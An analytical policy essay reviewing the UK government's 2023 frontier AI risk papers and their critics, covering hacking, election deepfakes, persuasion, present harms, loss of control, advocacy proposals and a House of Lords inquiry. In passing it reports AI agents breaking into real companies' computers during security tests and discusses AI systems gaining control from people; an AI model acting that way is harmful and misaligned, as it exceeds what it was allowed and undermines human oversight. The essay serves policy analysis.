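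This strongly supports DSIT's forecast of what AI systems would be able to do. It is weaker evidence of danger to the public, because the testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards and the targets were not real. The incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' computers during security tests are a more worrying sign of that danger.

The simulation and the disclosures both came later, so they do not show that the security assessment was wrong to call fully automated hacking unlikely by 2025. They also do not answer DSIT's question about whether attackers or defenders would gain more. To answer it, researchers would need to know how many attacks AI had helped to prevent as well as how many it had helped to carry out.

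### Elections and persuasion

The assessment expected political risks to become as significant as digital ones by 2025. The many elections of 2024 were an early test of that forecast. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had been on DSIT's review panel, examined 78 known cases of AI use in those elections. They found no intention to deceive in half of the cases. They also thought people could have made similar deceptive material cheaply without AI.

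This evidence weakens the more dramatic predictions, including Ramchurn's, and fits DSIT's remark that disinformation written by people was already cheap to produce. But a collection of known cases will miss convincing fakes that nobody noticed and messages people received privately. It also can't show how many votes changed.

Experiments on persuasion give more reason for concern. DSIT had written that AI might learn to influence people better than other people can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people will often tell a researcher they have changed their mind when they have nothing to lose by saying so.

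DSIT's speculation about superhuman persuasion has therefore held up better than its source for tailored disinformation would suggest. The results are compatible with the quiet elections of 2024, because the models have improved since then and because people in an experiment have already agreed to take part, while a propagandist first has to get a voter's attention.

### Existing risks and new ones

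Most of this evidence fits the security assessment's main finding, that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Fraud, hacking and political lies existed before chatbots, and in 2023 Andrew Rogoyski described AI fakes as an escalation of what social media had been doing for years. In 2026 the international scientific review of AI safety again found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The UK Government had discussed all three in 2023.

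But the finding would have been hard to disprove. The paper did not define what would count as a wholly new risk, and almost any harm can be described as a faster or larger version of an old one.

The clearest candidate for a new risk, an AI agent attacking a computer that nobody told it to attack, appeared after the papers' deadline. The UK government defined a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent", meaning someone who wants to do harm, but this kind of attack may involve no such person. The assessment had warned that unanticipated risks would almost certainly arise, some of them from the unpredictability of AI systems.

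## Harms already happening and the limits of the term frontier AI

Critics of the government's approach often complained that talk of catastrophe distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and false accusations of fraud. One way to test this complaint is to measure how much of the discussion paper DSIT gave to each kind of risk.

### How much space each risk received

The table gives approximate counts for the three headings in the UK Government's discussion paper, excluding captions. The online text is probably the one delegates received, since the web page's change log lists only the addition of Annex C.

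| Heading | Words | Share of words | Notes | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | 1,260 | 31% | 40 | 31% |
| Misuse | 1,580 | 39% | 56 | 44% |
| Loss of control | 1,250 | 31% | 32 | 25% |

In its paper, DSIT gave societal harms roughly as much space as loss of control, and more notes. It gave misuse the most space and the most notes. The paper therefore did not neglect bias, jobs and misinformation in favour of machines escaping human control.

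Length is a poor guide to how seriously an author takes a risk, though. Unfamiliar risks take longer to explain than familiar ones, and caveats add length too. DSIT used part of its section on loss of control to report that many experts thought it very unlikely, which made the paper longer but less alarming.

The headings also don't separate present harms from future ones. Under misuse, DSIT mentioned scams and ransomware attacks that had already happened. Its account of how people might gradually hand over control begins with recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients. But under societal harms, it speculated about future models learning from increasingly biased text written by other models. The word count under the first heading therefore doesn't show how much DSIT wrote about the present.

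Under that heading, false and unreliable information got roughly 550 words and bias about 460, but jobs only about 190. Much of the passage on jobs is reassuring. DSIT wrote that new technology had historically reduced the demand for dangerous work, that disruption was often temporary, and that 60 per cent of today's job categories did not exist in 1940. The last point shows that new kinds of work appear, but not what happened to the people who lost the old kinds. DSIT also suggested that the economy might return to the pattern before 1980, when new roles roughly made up for those lost to automation. This implies that new roles have not made up for the losses since then, though DSIT did not say so.

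Vague wording can make a harm seem smaller than it was. DSIT wrote that there had been examples of AI "nudging users towards harmful actions", but did not mention in the main text that anyone had died. Its note cites a news story about a man who ended his life after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him to.

Some of DSIT's citations for present harms are weak, although critics tend to treat these harms as better documented than future ones. DSIT listed "inciting violence" among the potential harms of frontier AI and cited a report about Facebook posts before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. For the claim that frontier AI could make public health crises worse, it cited a 2020 article about misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. These sources show that false information is dangerous, but not that frontier AI had added to the danger.

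### What the definition left out

A system that ranks job applicants, predicts crime or picks out suspicious benefit claims usually does only one task, so it isn't frontier AI under the government's definition, however many people it affects. DSIT said openly that it did not cover narrow systems, but none of the examples it gave decides whether somebody gets a job or a loan. They were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the image generator DALL·E 3.

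A diagram in the discussion paper sets out the scope of the summit, which included frontier AI and any narrow AI "with dangerous capabilities", such as models for bioengineering. The summit excluded "low risk narrow systems" and general-purpose models behind the frontier. The diagram has no obvious place for a narrow system that can't help anyone build a weapon but still harms many people. Officials would have had to call such a system either low risk or dangerous, and they don't seem to have meant "dangerous" in that sense.

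Nicole Wheeler gave two examples of such systems in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI and accompanying GO Science discussion*. She thought Sunak chose badly when he used benefit fraud detection to illustrate what AI could do for society. According to Wheeler, an algorithm in Michigan falsely accused more than 30,000 people of benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015, and one in Australia falsely accused around 400,000 between 2015 and 2019. She pointed out that people with little money are badly placed to challenge a decision by a secret algorithm.

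Wheeler criticised the speech but praised the discussion paper. Her examples are still the best evidence for the objection to the paper's scope, because both algorithms caused harm before ChatGPT existed and neither was a general-purpose model.

Kieran Zucker, who lectures on health data science at Leeds, objected that task-specific AI was much more common than frontier AI, that organisations were already selling and using it, and that Sunak had drawn on it for the examples in his speech. He thought most of the risks of frontier AI applied equally to task-specific AI.

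Zucker's point is right for many of the risks. A narrow system can be biased, hard to explain and unreliable on unfamiliar data. But it is usually easier to test. If a tool reads one type of scan, a hospital can check its results against the correct diagnoses and work out how often it fails. Nobody can do the same for every use of a model that will answer almost any question, which was one of DSIT's main reasons for concern. The point is strong for societal harms but weak for the kind of loss of control in which an AI system acts to increase its own influence, because a system that can do only one thing is much less likely to do that.

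DSIT also did not apply its definition of frontier AI strictly. It excluded AlphaFold in the introduction but discussed AlphaFold2 in the passage on biological weapons, because frontier models could be used with it. In the section on loss of control, it used recommendation and medical algorithms, which are also narrow systems, to show that people keep trusting flawed software when it is cheap or effective. The benefit algorithms would have shown this at least as well, so the definition doesn't fully explain why DSIT left them out.

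Excluding models behind the frontier causes a different problem, because criminals can keep using an old model after a better one appears, and the old one may be cheaper and easier to run in private. The models that DSIT described in 2023 are now far behind the best, so the same diagram would put them out of scope today, though they can still produce false information and biased answers. The UK government's security assessment partly avoids this problem because it covered generative AI in general and warned that freely available models were spreading quickly, even though most lagged behind the frontier.

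Before the event, the UK government explained the summit's narrow scope in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It said other risks were best handled through existing international processes and each country's own policies. In Britain, this meant the work announced in the white paper on AI regulation and wider work across government. Officials wanted the summit to complement these efforts, not duplicate them.

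This is a sensible way to plan a two-day meeting, but it depends on someone making progress elsewhere. The government said countries should "continue to work at pace" on the full range of risks, while Sunak said in his speech that he would not rush to regulate. Brent Mittelstadt thought this reluctance was a mistake. He pointed out that lawmakers had set out society's values in non-discrimination laws and the 1995 European data protection directive well before modern AI, without waiting to see what companies would build.

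GO-Science explained its choice of subject in a similar way. In the UK Government's foresight report, it called the importance of reducing today's risks "very substantial" but did not discuss them in detail because other publications already had. It referred readers to reports by Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute, the International Monetary Fund and others.

DSIT was less helpful because it said it had omitted many risks but did not name them. Readers can't tell whether officials chose to leave a subject to others or didn't think of it. A short list would have answered some of the criticism in advance.

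### Different verdicts on the same papers

Academics who responded to the papers and the speech disagreed about whether the government was neglecting present harms, partly because they had expected different things. Early signs from the summit had led Mittelstadt to fear a focus on "far-fetched long-term risks", so he was relieved that the papers said more about known, near-term risks to society. They were better than he had feared, but he still identified a serious gap in them.

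Gopal Ramchurn also saw an improvement, but he was thinking mainly of misuse. He wrote that the government's attention was shifting from existential risk to "more real risks such as the misuse and abuse of AI technologies", and he was especially worried about misinformation in the coming British and American elections. On his view, DSIT's section on misuse, the longest of its three, counts as attention to present risks, though someone who associates misuse with bioweapons would probably say it is about future ones.

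Ramchurn still thought the report concentrated too much on language models. As an example of what it missed, he cited lawsuits against Facebook over its effects on young adults' mental health. DSIT did mention the recommendation algorithms that help decide what people see on such sites, but only in connection with extremist content.

Kerry McInerney welcomed the growing awareness of AI's risks but did not want people to label bias and misinformation "mere 'social harms'" and set them aside. DSIT's discussion paper doesn't do this. It puts societal harms first and covers false information under two headings, as an accident and as deliberate deception.

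It also wrote that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. This groups bias with the unintended goals that DSIT feared in more advanced systems. Some critics may dislike that too, since it makes discrimination sound like a fault for engineers to fix. GO-Science was more careful, writing that bias was "not purely a technical challenge" and that reducing it would also require public engagement and governance.

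McInerney also demanded that any conversation about AI safety consider how AI could worsen political and economic inequality. DSIT's discussion paper is weaker on this point, because it treats inequality mainly as something that gets into training data and makes models biased, and hardly considers whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. GO-Science did more, warning that errors by AI tools could deepen inequality. In its scenario about disruption to work, people with the skills to oversee AI do well while unemployment and poverty rise.

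Mike Cook and Gina Neff were more critical, though mainly of Sunak's speech and the summit rather than the papers. Cook thought the alarming parts of the speech distracted people from risks that were already real. Neff wanted the summit to cover digital skills and how to work with powerful AI tools, and thought leaving them out created its own risks "for people, communities, and the planet".

One of Cook's criticisms does apply to the papers. He complained that the reports and speeches kept using the phrase "AI safety" although nobody had agreed on what it meant. The discussion paper's glossary has no entry for it. The security assessment defines safety and security together as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population", which is broad enough to include wrongful accusations of fraud and unfair dismissal. But most of its six pages are about criminals, terrorists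 and propagandists, and a reader could reasonably ask why the other harms covered by the definition get so little attention.

The claim that catastrophe distracts from present harms needs evidence that attention to one reduced attention to the other. Cook gave none, though he had little room in a short comment for journalists. The claim is plausible for a speech or a two-day summit, where time spent on one subject leaves less for the rest. It is less plausible for a paper published online, because DSIT could have added a page about benefit algorithms without cutting anything on loss of control.

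More widely, interest in extreme risk may draw attention and funding away from present harms, since ministers, funders and newspapers have limited time and money. Researchers could check whether spending on discrimination or consumer protection fell as interest in extreme risk grew. DSIT reported this argument, citing an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna that urged people to focus on the real harms of AI instead of the end of humanity. A House of Lords committee later called on the government to rebalance its approach for similar reasons.

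### Four alleged omissions

The table shows how the three papers dealt with four subjects that critics thought the government had neglected.

| Subject | Discussion paper | Foresight report | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | Not covered | Brief mentions of energy use and environmental impact | Not covered |
| Copyright in training data | Not covered | Brief mentions of legal challenges and of rights over training data | Not covered |
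| Workers | About 190 words and a chart | A scenario about lost jobs, and a warning that they could cause instability | Not covered |
| Automated decisions in public services | Warns of bias in recruitment, lending and healthcare, but does not mention benefits or policing | Notes that decisions about access to services and about criminality carry different risks | Warns of "biased and discriminatory systems" |

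Mittelstadt called the lack of attention to the environmental impact of frontier AI "a huge oversight". This is a fair description of the discussion paper, in which DSIT compared unsafe AI to carbon emissions but did not mention the emissions from running AI. GO-Science, however, wrote that AI's growing energy needs could affect the environment, listed energy use among the subjects that needed more consideration, and promised more on the environment in its longer report on the scenarios.

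Ramchurn also objected to the energy demands of AI technologies that "add little value to the poorest in society". Will Cavendish of the engineering firm Arup, who did not mention the papers, thought the world could not solve climate change without AI. If he is right, the energy use may be justified, but nobody can judge that without an estimate of how much energy AI uses, which the discussion paper does not give.

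Mittelstadt wrote that the business models behind frontier AI "may be built on theft of intellectual property". He was arguing for regulation, not reviewing the papers, but the discussion paper is open to the same criticism. Many writers would have found its treatment of intellectual property one-sided. DSIT described frontier models as "extremely valuable intellectual property" and worried that hackers or employees might steal them. It also said developers trained them on digitised books and text from the internet, but did not ask whether the writers had agreed.

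GO-Science did raise copyright, but partly from the developers' point of view. It noted that the outcome of legal challenges could affect developers' access to good data, and that some companies were offering to cover their customers' legal costs in copyright disputes. Elsewhere it acknowledged, in a single sentence, issues around the rights to material in training data. The courts had not settled these issues in 2023, so officials had reason not to predict the result, but they could still have described the dispute.

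The papers do discuss workers, so the criticism on this subject is about depth. DSIT's passage on jobs names IT, finance and law as the sectors most exposed to disruption. It doesn't mention employers using AI to monitor, manage or dismiss staff, which workers may experience long before a machine takes over their whole job. GO-Science went further than DSIT into the politics of job losses. It asked whether the tax system should respond to large profits from automation, and whether higher productivity could improve people's work-life balance.

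The gap on public services is the hardest to defend. DSIT listed better public services among the opportunities of AI, and Sunak recommended AI for catching benefit fraud, so the government was promoting the kind of use that had gone wrong in Michigan and Australia. DSIT did write that people may be unable to find out whether an AI system treated them differently because of their race or gender, but it gave no example of this happening in a decision by a public authority.

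### The open letter and the summit's agenda

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Britain's Trades Union Congress helped to coordinate the letter. Its examples of existing harms included people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and predictive policing. Civil society groups that attended the summit also issued a joint statement calling on governments to prioritise regulation.

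Both groups were responding to the summit rather than the three papers, and no paper could have answered the complaint about who attended. The discussion paper would have met a few of the letter's other points, since DSIT named lending as a field where biased decisions could have profound consequences, but it did not cover dismissal by algorithm or predictive policing.

The government could reply that societal harms were on the summit's agenda. Its *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November* (2023) describes discussions among governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academics. The first roundtable covered misuse, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and another covered the risks of integrating frontier AI into society.

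The roundtable summaries show that the summit did not discuss only catastrophe. They address the concerns of the letter's signatories less fully, because the roundtable was still about frontier AI, and the software that scores loan applications or sends police to particular streets is usually narrow AI. The government also published the summaries as chair of the summit and not as policy, so they did not commit ministers to acting on what participants had said.

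### The influence of AI companies

Several academics suspected that the companies building frontier AI had too much say in how the government described it. Cook wrote that "it's clear to see the influence of private companies on the government's messaging", and wanted ministers to stop corporations from dictating the rules. Carissa Véliz, commenting on Oxford's page, linked Sunak's sudden interest in AI to powerful men with ties to big technology companies. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought a few "opaque tech firms" were effectively governing the technology, but he was more hopeful and welcomed the prospect of democracies taking over.

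Some of this criticism concerned who tests AI models. Sunak had said that only the developers did, and gave this as a reason for the government to step in. Cook replied that public bodies, campaign groups and research labs around the world tested AI too. Wheeler also thought Sunak was wrong, because companies hired outside experts to test their systems. Tests by hired experts are less independent, since a company can choose the experts and decide what they see. Zucker found Sunak inconsistent for saying that companies should not mark their own homework while seeming content to let them carry on doing it.

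None of these critics identified a passage in the papers that a company had shaped. Three of the eight people on DSIT's review panel worked for AI companies (William Isaac at Google DeepMind, Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face and Sara Hooker at Cohere's research lab), but this is weak evidence of a bias towards extreme risk. DSIT cited work by all three in its section on societal harms, along with work by a fourth reviewer, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.

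The companies more likely influenced the papers through what they published, which officials had to rely on. DSIT cited OpenAI for GPT-4's exam results and Anthropic for how much text its model Claude could read at once. The security assessment judged it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private companies' progress, and GO-Science noted that independent experts generally could not examine the inner workings of the leading models.

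This reliance extended to present harms. DSIT wrote that developers can reduce bias when they select training data and during or after training. Its only source was *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in which Anthropic researchers tested whether models gave less biased answers when told to. This is useful evidence about finished models, but it doesn't show that selecting training data more carefully reduces bias. DSIT should have looked for an independent study, because an AI company has an obvious interest in sounding reassuring on this subject.

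The papers also contain criticism that the companies can't have welcomed. DSIT warned that a few firms could gain so much market power that people would have less say over how their data was used, and that this could lead to surveillance and erode democratic norms. Its only mention of concerns about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, was in a note. GO-Science wrote in its main text that the risks of market concentration might be worse if the makers of a few closed models had "disproportionate influence over their regulation".

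## Those who welcomed the attention to extreme risk and those who wanted more

People who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe wanted the government to acknowledge the danger publicly and then tackle it. The three papers went some way towards acknowledging the danger, but officials had not written them to tackle it. Several of these people thought the government's wider response was too weak.

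### Official recognition

The UK Government's press release stressed that the paper was its first official report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Researchers who worked on extreme risk had good reason to value it, because DSIT had listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biased lending, given sources and opposing views on it, and concluded that it needed further study.

DSIT also included some of their more specific arguments in the UK Government's discussion paper. It wrote that AI might speed up AI research, leaving people "less time to prepare for the associated risks". It reported that some researchers thought AI systems acting to reduce human control was "the default consequence" of how the technology was developing. It even mentioned that someone might deliberately give a system dangerous goals, for example because they see advanced AI as humanity's natural successor.

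Some of the paper's discussion of extreme risk drew on work by the same researchers who welcomed it. DSIT cited Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on unsolved safety problems. It cited Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, on forecasts. This group's approval is therefore weak evidence that the paper was right.

Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, gave the clearest praise for the discussion paper as an achievement. Before the summit, he had helped run a workshop that produced six aims for it, one of which was to increase awareness and understanding of the risks. Heim later cited the paper, along with the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, as evidence that the summit had met this aim, but he did not assess the paper's contents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, reproduced Heim's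 verdict in *On the UK Summit* (2023).

Mowshowitz thought raising awareness was the strongest item on Heim's list, but also a warning sign, because the phrase is often "code for not actually doing anything". He added that national security officials still seemed to care only about misuse by foreign adversaries. The security assessment gives this some support, since it concentrates on malicious people and doesn't discuss existential risk, although it also covers a much shorter period.

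Another reader skimmed the papers and posted extracts on an online forum that week. The reader thought the papers looked like a good introduction to AI risk, and also noticed that mentions of catastrophic risk usually came with a reminder that the subject was controversial.

DSIT's discussion paper was more useful than the summit on at least one subject that mattered to this group, AI agents. Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended the summit, reported that delegates had said almost nothing about agents, which Mowshowitz called an unfortunate oversight. The paper devoted a passage to them, explaining how developers wrap a model in software that prompts it to make a plan, carry out each step and use tools such as a web browser. It also said that leading companies wanted to build agents more capable than people.

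Qiu also reported broad agreement at the summit that the models of 2023 could not take control from people. Delegates thought the danger over the next couple of years was that people would give models too much control. Mowshowitz agreed, and expected people to hand over control as soon as it was profitable. This is the more gradual of the two routes to losing control in DSIT's paper, so although Mowshowitz was very worried about extinction, he did not expect the first trouble to come from a hostile machine.

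### Praise for the summit and the institute

Much of the approval from people worried about extreme risk was for other things the government did that week. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, was pleased with progress in several areas and wanted governments to build on it. The campaign group PauseAI called the plan to test models before release a step in the right direction. In Mowshowitz's account, neither mentioned the papers.

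Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, was similarly positive. In reactions the university published after the summit, he praised the new safety institutes, the decision to have Yoshua Bengio lead a report on the state of the science, and the inclusion of China. He thought the most important achievement was agreement on the security risks of AI alongside its other risks to society. The papers may have contributed to that agreement, but Trager didn't say so.

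The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* mentioned the papers only in passing, as background to Sunak's speech. The Center had organised the statement on extinction that Sunak quoted, so it naturally gave that part of the speech prominence. Like HuffPost UK, the newsletter left out the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" when it quoted him on losing control, but it did report his remark that some experts think this will never happen.

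### Complaints that the government was too mild

Mowshowitz paid close attention to how official documents described disaster. The Bletchley Declaration said that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He wrote that "catastrophic" was not as good as "existential" or "extinction", but would have to do. The distinction matters because humanity could recover from most catastrophes but not from extinction.

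Mowshowitz was judging the declaration, but a reader could make the same complaint about DSIT's discussion paper, which never uses the word "extinction" in its main text. DSIT did write that a loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", and "permanent" conveys much of what he thought was missing. GO-Science's foresight report went further, directly discussing a threat to human existence.

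The complaint about hedging is easier to support. In the section on loss of control, DSIT told readers seven times that experts disagreed or doubted the danger. It ended the summary at the top with "although this is contested" and called the risk hypothetical and hotly disputed in the last sentence. Each caveat is accurate, but one or two would have been enough. DSIT put less emphasis on expert disagreement over biological weapons, where its evidence was also thin.

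The Center for AI Safety wrote that voluntary commitments by companies were no substitute for binding law. It also warned that even ideal safety tests would not remove the danger, because armed forces might deliberately build dangerous systems and people might hand important decisions to AI.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, commented on the safety policies that the government had asked companies to publish. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he called most of the requests "fine asks" but thought that company policy could not address some priorities. Mowshowitz, who joked that nobody was harder to please than Soares, summarised Soares's view as better than nothing and obviously not enough.

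Bengio, who had commented on DSIT's draft, also wanted much more than research. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined Chinese and Western experts in a statement that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They called for independent audits, compulsory registration of the most capable models, and red lines that would require developers to shut down at once any system that crossed them. The statement is about policy, not the papers, but it shows how far a reviewer's position could be from DSIT's modest conclusion.

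DSIT ended its paper by asking for further research, a shared understanding of the risks and continued international cooperation. The main text does not discuss pausing or stopping the development of more powerful models, though the idea appears in the title of a news story in the notes.

Delegates who read only the discussion paper would not have learned that some serious researchers wanted governments to stop companies building more powerful systems until the companies could show those systems were safe. The omission doesn't show that officials were protecting the industry from this idea, because DSIT had set out to describe capabilities and risks, and it did not assess milder measures such as licensing either.

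### The *Taking control* criteria

Miotti (2025) set the most demanding standard in *Taking control*. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, wrote it for the 2023 summit, although the current copy carries a later date. He described three possible outcomes, which he called insufficient, adequate and excellent.

Governments at an insufficient summit would endorse voluntary measures and let companies govern themselves. At an adequate one, they would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit scaling, which means building ever larger and more autonomous systems. At an excellent one, they would agree on concrete limits and commit to ending the race to build AGI.

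The table compares the discussion paper with Miotti's main requirements, but only as an illustration, because he wrote them for the summit.

| Requirement | Grade | Discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge that continued frontier AI development poses an extinction risk | Adequate | Partly: reports that many experts fear a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, but doesn't mention extinction |
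| Agree in principle to limit scaling | Adequate | No: expects scaling to continue for several years and proposes no limit |
| Require proof of safety before development or deployment | Adequate | No: says that adequate safety standards do not yet exist |
| Make an international regime a priority | Adequate | Partly: calls for countries to work together, but proposes no institution or treaty |
| Set concrete limits and end the race to AGI | Excellent | No: describes the dangers of a race, but not how to end it |

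The paper falls well short of adequate, but DSIT did not recommend leaving safety to the companies, so the paper doesn't match what Miotti described as insufficient. DSIT wrote that a company that bound itself to strict standards could fall behind its rivals, which supports Miotti's case against voluntary commitments.

Most of the requirements are also unreasonable for a background paper. Officials can't commit governments to a treaty in a document that is explicitly not government policy. DSIT could reasonably have met only the first requirement in full, by writing, accurately, that some experts believed a loss of control might lead to human extinction. Leaving that out made the paper less informative about what was in dispute.

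Miotti mainly criticised responsible capability scaling, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed in its separate suggestions for companies on 27 October. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and decides how to respond. Miotti objected that development could continue until somebody showed that a model was dangerous, whereas in nuclear power and other risky industries the company must show that its plans are safe. He also objected that companies could abandon their own rules if they thought a competitor was taking greater risks.

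He proposed a worldwide cap on the computing used to train a model. The cap would start at 10^24 operations, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT, and only one international laboratory could exceed it. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to prove to a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably small.

Nobody knew how to provide such proof. Miotti admitted this, and DSIT had similarly described safety testing as "ad-hoc". A rule requiring proof that no company can supply is in effect a ban until the science improves.

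DSIT and Miotti therefore started from a similar view of the science. DSIT concluded that researchers should develop better tests, and Miotti that companies should stop until they had such tests. Which response is better depends largely on how much warning people would get. Governments can study the problem first and impose limits later if dangerous abilities appear gradually and researchers can detect them, but research alone could come too late if those abilities appear suddenly or spread before anyone notices. DSIT itself said that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have, which supports Miotti's position.

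However, his evidence that the danger was close was no stronger than DSIT's. He relied on exam results, a 1998 extrapolation of computing power and forecasts by the heads of AI companies, whose commercial interests GO-Science had warned about. He also cited polls, which are evidence that his proposals might be popular but not that the risk is high. In one poll, commissioned by Control AI, 74 per cent of British respondents wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities.

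Miotti wrote that the frontier models of the time were not yet powerful enough to threaten extinction, but his cap would have limited companies to models about the size of one already in public use as a chatbot. He wanted a safety margin because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. That is a sensible reason for some margin, but a government would also need to know what it was giving up, and Miotti said only that most AI development would be unaffected.

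### What expert disagreement proves

Both those who thought the government alarmist and those who thought it timid often pointed to disagreement among experts. Harish Tayyar Madabushi told the Science Media Centre that it would be premature to regulate because of a perceived existential threat, especially when researchers disagreed so much about it.

At the end of the summit, a reporter asked Sunak when people should start losing sleep over existential risk. Sunak replied that they shouldn't, because there was a debate about it. Mowshowitz wrote that a debate did not seem like a reason to sleep well, though he agreed with Sunak that governments should act despite the uncertainty.

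The same difference affects how people read DSIT's caveats. Readers who fear extinction take "hotly disputed" to mean that many experts consider a permanent disaster possible, and they see that the government has proposed only more research. Those who think the fear is exaggerated see that officials devoted a whole section to something many experts consider very unlikely.

People also disagreed about how much attention the summit had given to extinction. Control AI complained that the declaration did not mention it and that Sunak had avoided the word in his closing remarks. But Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education at Oxford, told the university that there was still "a very strong focus on the long-term risks", including extinction, at the expense of people already harmed by surveillance. Both complaints could be fair, since Control AI was comparing the summit with Sunak's earlier warnings and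 Shi was comparing it with the attention given to social justice.

Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself settle whether to worry. Suppose half of them put the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 and the other half at one in ten. Someone who trusts both groups equally should put it at about 5 per cent, which is still worrying. If 99 per cent of the experts belong to the first group, and each expert's view counts equally, the figure falls to about 0.1 per cent.

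The answer depends on how many experts hold each view, how large a risk they have in mind, and how much to trust them. DSIT wrote that there were "many experts" on both sides but gave no numbers, so readers could reach either conclusion without contradicting the paper.

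## What the House of Lords inquiry concluded

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, spent nearly seven months examining many of the same risks and questioned witnesses in public. It published its conclusions in *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee called fears that AI threatened human existence exaggerated, but it also wanted compulsory safety tests because it couldn't rule out a disaster that killed thousands of people.

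### How the inquiry worked

According to *Large language models*, UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, the inquiry opened on 7 July 2023. That was more than three months before ministers announced the three papers. The inquiry aimed to work out how large language models would probably develop over three years and what the government should do about them. Its 13 members, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised them.

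Some witnesses knew the October papers well. John McDermid and Irene Solaiman had commented on DSIT's text, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned the Government Office for Science on 28 November. The committee published its evidence, and its notes usually identify the answer or submission behind a claim, so readers can look up who made the claim and what interest they had in making it. They can't do this with the security assessment.

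### Use of the October papers

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the three papers in at least 14 of its more than 430 notes, mostly as sources of fact. For example, it used DSIT's figure for the growth in computing power, and it agreed with DSIT that companies had little market incentive to provide safeguards. It cited the foresight report for the point that sudden gains in ability are hard to predict.

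The committee's main finding on security was that language models would make existing crimes easier before they created new kinds of risk. This closely matches the security assessment, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because the committee used the assessment as a source. Several witnesses and regulators had also told the committee much the same thing.

The committee reported one part of DSIT's evidence inaccurately. It described the published researchers in DSIT's surveys as "industry respondents", and it left out the words "median" and "more than" when it reported their estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035.

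The committee came closest to criticising the papers when it said it had found "little consistency in terms or methods across the literature", with all three among its examples. It later added that the lack of shared terms made it difficult to judge how large the risks were. This is a framing criticism about how authors named and sorted the risks, and it applies to the whole field. The committee did not review the papers or identify a false claim in them.

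### How the committee ranked the risks

DSIT had sorted risks by cause, but the committee sorted security risks by size. Its scale came from the National Risk Register, the government's public guide to emergencies that Britain might face.

| Kind of risk | Size | Judgement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks | Minor to moderate: at most about 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds | The most immediate security risks over three years | Security companies, regulators, police and intelligence bodies |
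| Societal risks | No scale | Language models are "particularly prone to discrimination and bias" | Research on training data, and submissions from academics, charities and companies |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds | Not likely within three years, but possible | Early studies of what models could do, and witnesses on the lack of warning signs |
| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and very probably not within ten | Divided witnesses, and surveys |

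The near-term security risks were cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. For each, the committee described a reasonable worst case, such as a national election whose result people disputed for years. To give a sense of scale, it cited the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, and the 93 deaths from terrorism in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021.

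These figures measure the damage such attacks did without language models. The evidence of what AI added was weaker, as it had been in DSIT's paper. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that the Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that comparable material could now be made for $1,000. He also said that models' safeguards stopped only 15 per cent of requests for disinformation. The committee reported his figures without an independent check, although it had warned that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or playing down risk.

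The committee was less careful than DSIT about biological weapons. It cited the same classroom exercise as evidence that models could already identify dangerous pathogens and explain how to engineer them. It added that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities, but didn't repeat DSIT's warning that studies had not controlled for web search.

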